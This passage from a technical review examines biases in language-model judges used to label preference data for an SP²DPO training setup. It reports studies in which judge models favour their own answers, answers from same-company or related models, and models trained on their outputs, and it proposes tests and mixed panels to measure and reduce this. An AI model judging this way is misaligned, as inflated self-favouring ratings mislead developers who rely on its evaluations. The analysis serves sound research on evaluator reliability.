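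The conservative prompt invites annotators to doubt the label, which should reduce deference to it. Still, in the published reasoning pair, all nine ratings indicated confidence in a doubtful winner. That is consistent with deference to the label, but it could equally be an ordinary mistake.

Even a modest effect would matter. Suppose an annotator rates a pair's magnitude at 0.8, and seeing the label raises its confidence from 0.5 to 0.7. The effective gap then rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and β from 0.138 to 0.181. Wrongly labelled pairs are most at risk, because an annotator that relies on the label will not lower its confidence when it should.

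Swapping the two headings on a sample of pairs would test this. If the annotators judge the texts, their confidence should fall sharply when the prompt presents the worse answer as the winner. If it stays high, they are largely repeating the label. Running all nine calls on 1,000 pairs would take 9,000 calls, less than 2% of the original number. Also swapping the order of the answers in half of the sample would separate the effect of the heading from that of position.

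Varying the order within the existing nine calls would be a poor fix, because SP²DPO takes a median over three prompts. If the true gap is 0.4, and showing the winner first adds 0.2 while showing it second subtracts 0.2, then two calls with the winner first and one with it second give ratings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The median is 0.6, which includes the full order effect. The mean, 0.47, is closer but still too high, because three calls can't be split evenly between two orders.

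A better design would name the answers A and B, ask for a signed rating from −1 to 1, and average each annotator's ratings over the two orders. With three annotators and one wording each, this takes six calls per pair instead of nine. The annotators would no longer know which answer the dataset prefers, so a negative average would be independent evidence that the label is wrong. The developer could then remove the pair or send it to a person.

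## Self-preference: do judge models favour their own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or that of related models, more than the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a judge that chooses its own answer may be choosing the better one.

In the following invented example, three judges each compare their own answers with a rival's, and people compare the same pairs.

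| Judge | Judge picks its own answer | People pick that answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a strong writer | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B, a weak writer | 40% | 25% | +15 |
| C, a weak writer that picks at random | 50% | 25% | +25 |

A chose its own answers no more often than humans did, while B gave itself 15 more wins per hundred than humans gave it. Raw win rates alone would make A look the most biased and B the least. Verified results, such as whether a program runs, can replace human choices in this comparison. C differs most from the human choices, but it chooses at random and doesn't favour its own answers. Those answers are usually worse than the rival's, so random choices give them more wins than they deserve. A good measure of self-preference therefore has to account for poor judging as well as the quality of a model's answers.

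### The early claim about self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

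Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have strengthened both scores.

They had no human ratings of the summaries, but they pointed out that when two models judged the same pairs, their rates of choosing themselves added up to more than 100%, even though two models can't both be better than each other. Judge C shows why this argument is incomplete. Suppose GPT-4's summary is better 70% of the time, GPT-4 judges accurately and GPT-3.5 guesses. GPT-4 will then choose its own summary 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 will choose its own 50% of the time, a total of 120% without any favouritism.

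### Favouritism or poor judging?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which the judge had written the worse of two answers and measured how likely it was to choose that answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival, and measured again:

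self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

For judge C, both probabilities are 50%, so the difference is 0. The table shows how the control affected the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval questions.

| Parameters | Picked its own losing answer | After subtracting the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
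| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge looked the most biased only because its choices were close to random. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes, but it chose its own losing answers about twice as often as it chose another model's.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. A large reduction was almost certain because the raw measure counts every vote for the judge's own losing answer, including votes that are effectively random. This doesn't mean the control would also account for 90% of the bias found with a better measure.

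The control cast particular doubt on the original summarisation result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

The control can also remove too much, because if the substitute answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, subtracting the second probability cancels favouritism towards the whole model family. Two losing answers are also not always equally bad, although Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall.

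### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. A version of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged equal pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The measure is

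self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − baseline

In equal pairs written by two other models, one answer is designated as the target. The baseline is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the target.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Seven of the 20 models couldn't reliably identify the better answer even when the quality gap was large. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured other models by more than eight, and three were within eight points either way.

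These figures are less exact than they look, for two reasons. First, the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the margin that defines an equal pair, so many of the pairs treated as equal probably differed in quality. Second, the baseline can't remove a judge's general taste for length or style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does. Every pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that likes bullet points and uses many of them will score as self-preferring, even if it gives other models' bullet points the same credit.

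The proposed remedy asks the judge to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decides the verdict. In four models with strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict sometimes slightly increased the bias.

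### One answer, eight judges

The best recent evidence for self-preference comes from holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The measure is

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

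All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of them.

| Judge | Own answer beats a rival's | Places gained from its own judging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 mostly deserved its wins, since the panel as a whole also ranked its answers first. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers below most others, but higher than the other judges did.

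On average, the eight judges overrated their own answers, whatever the correct ranking is. The eight models must win 50% of comparisons on average, but the judges preferred their own answers 65% of the time, an excess of about 15 points, or 1.07 places. This result holds even if the other seven judges are not a reliable standard for assessing each one. A planned review by physicians is incomplete, but it could not change the average excess, only show which judges overrated their own answers most.

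Poor judging doesn't explain much of this either. Random mistakes would move the best answers down and leave average ones roughly where they were. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fairly average ones, yet both moved their own answers up.

The size of the effect depends on the task. When the same models judged simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges but almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5, and cites earlier work in which that model strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical answers. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in the one judge that had also written some of the newspaper summaries in their test. Its scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores.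 However, a test of one model could easily miss a small effect.

Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Presumably it lowered the scores of other models' answers even more. A strength label depends on the gap between two answers, so a judge that gives its own answers low scores may still exaggerate how much better they are than the alternatives.

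### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated a judge's view of its own work from its familiarity with its own prose by using work that models had selected rather than written. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

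The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without being told where they came from. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than the others. The average advantage was 0.18 points, both before and after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each selection's quality. The adjusted advantage disappeared when the team excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

This result only partly supports the sceptics. The design removed prose style, which may be the main cause of self-preference in ordinary text. The average effect was near zero, but it varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points in a model that let it differ by judge. Some judges therefore probably favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

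In a second experiment, the judges saw selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was true half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same selections labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "another language model" label. When the team repeated the test with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

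In the medical study, by contrast, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed the real name of the model behind every answer. The names let judges identify their rivals' answers as well as their own, and some judges may have given more credit to a rival with a good reputation.

SP²DPO's prompts don't mention who wrote the answers, which is a sensible precaution, but most of the self-preference in the medical study was present even when no names were given.

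### Favouring relatives

Judges also favour text from related models. Awuni and colleagues measured this in four families of open models, using judges that never assessed their own answers. A simple comparison of how often a judge supports its own family and how often it supports the others mostly reflected the quality of each family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

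Each of the four model families received more support from its own judges than from the others. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Accounting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs barely changed the estimated effect.

Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text by related models. The judges assigned each token of a relative's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't show that predictable text causes the preference, because similar training could also lead a relative to write the kind of answer the judge rates highly.

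The results from Ansari and colleagues suggest that a model can favour answers from another model by the same company almost as much as its own. Their eight models formed four pairs, with both models in a pair coming from the same company. If each model had favoured only its own answers, averaging the rankings from the two models in a pair would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places, but the average was 1.27. Together with the figure of 1.22 for models judging their own answers, this implies that a model ranks its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other companies do, and the other model in its pair ranks them about 1.2 places higher.

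Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can process images write captions and score them. All 12 favoured their own captions. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour each other's, although some came from other organisations. A panel of judges from four companies may therefore still consist of four related models.

### Preference leakage

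A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against each other.

The leakage score is the percentage by which each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' rates for that student. For example, if A's student wins 60% of comparisons when A judges and 40% when B judges, the average is 50%. A's rate is 10 points above the average, so the leakage is 10/50, or 20%.

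The table shows the leakage for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative from the same company wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose the winner of each pair for DPO training | 5.2% |

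Leakage was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama were the two teachers. It also doesn't seem to depend on recognition, since the teachers were no better than chance at picking out their own students' text. However, a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had inherited some features from their teachers. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

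The last row of the table is the closest to SP²DPO, but the link in SP²DPO is weaker still, because the annotators neither wrote the answers nor chose the winners and only influenced how strongly each pair trained the student. GPT-4's original ratings decided the winners, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained students on AlpacaEval, so some leakage is likely. Ordinary DPO used the same winners, so the leakage would have helped it too and should largely cancel when the two methods are compared.

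### What happens to a strength label

Self-preference makes a strength label too high when a model related to the annotator wrote the winner, and too low when a related model wrote the loser. Suppose the true gap is 0.40 and the annotator overrates text from related models by 0.15. It will rate the gap at 0.55 if a related model wrote the winner and at 0.25 if a related model wrote the loser. No general adjustment to the annotator's scale can correct both errors.

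The risk is highest when the same model writes and labels the answers. SP²DPO avoided this because its answers came from UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, before any of SP²DPO's three annotators existed. UltraFeedback contains text from older OpenAI models and from open models trained on their output, so GPT-5-mini may have favoured some of it. The small leakage between distantly related models suggests that any such effect would be modest.

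A researcher could test this with the stored ratings, without new model calls. For each pair, they would subtract the average rating of the other two annotators from GPT-5-mini's. If GPT-5-mini favours OpenAI's models, the difference should be higher when an OpenAI model wrote the winner and lower when one wrote the loser. Awuni and colleagues recommend this comparison, which holds the text fixed and changes only the judge.

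The scores of the SP²DPO students measure how well each annotator's labels suit each student, so they are weak evidence about favouritism. The Qwen student did best with GPT-5-mini's labels and the Gemma student with Qwen-Max's, so neither did best with labels from its own company's model. But both leads over the next annotator were only about 0.7 points, from single training runs. If family made no difference, an unrelated annotator would still come first for both students in four cases out of nine. More importantly, the students hadn't written any of the answers that the annotators rated, so the annotators had no opportunity to favour the students' text.

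### What a mixed panel dilutes

Averaging works well against favouritism that differs from model to model. If one of three annotators overrates a gap by 0.15 because a related model wrote the winning text, this adds only 0.05 to the average. If a model related to a second annotator wrote the losing text, the two errors may cancel.

Koyama and colleagues built a panel by combining the caption scores of five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. The panel's self-preference score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 to 3.03 for three judges alone. It agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did on one dataset and slightly less well on another. They chose this panel from several because its self-preference score was closest to zero, so the reduction is probably somewhat overstated.

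A developer could go further and exclude an annotator from any pair in which a related model wrote one of the answers. Different annotators would then rate different pairs, so the labels would need an offset correction, which SP²DPO does not require.

Averaging doesn't remove a preference for model-written prose that all the annotators share, or any other shared bias. Most of the measures described above can't detect this preference. Awuni et al., Ansari et al. and Koyama et al. all compare judges mainly with other judges, so their measures count anything that every judge favours as quality.

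There is little direct evidence that judge models share a taste. Panickssery and colleagues' judges usually scored human summaries lower than models' summaries, but the human summaries may have been worse. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, apparently because of the AI answers' length and language. All five of Soumik's judges showed a formatting bias, which is a clearer example of a shared taste because both versions had the same content.

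In UltraFeedback, language models wrote both answers in most pairs, so a shared preference for a style distorts a label only when one answer has more of that style than the other. This bias would matter more in a dataset that pairs human answers with models' answers. To measure it, a developer would need human ratings of preference strength for the same pairs, including some where the plainer answer is better.
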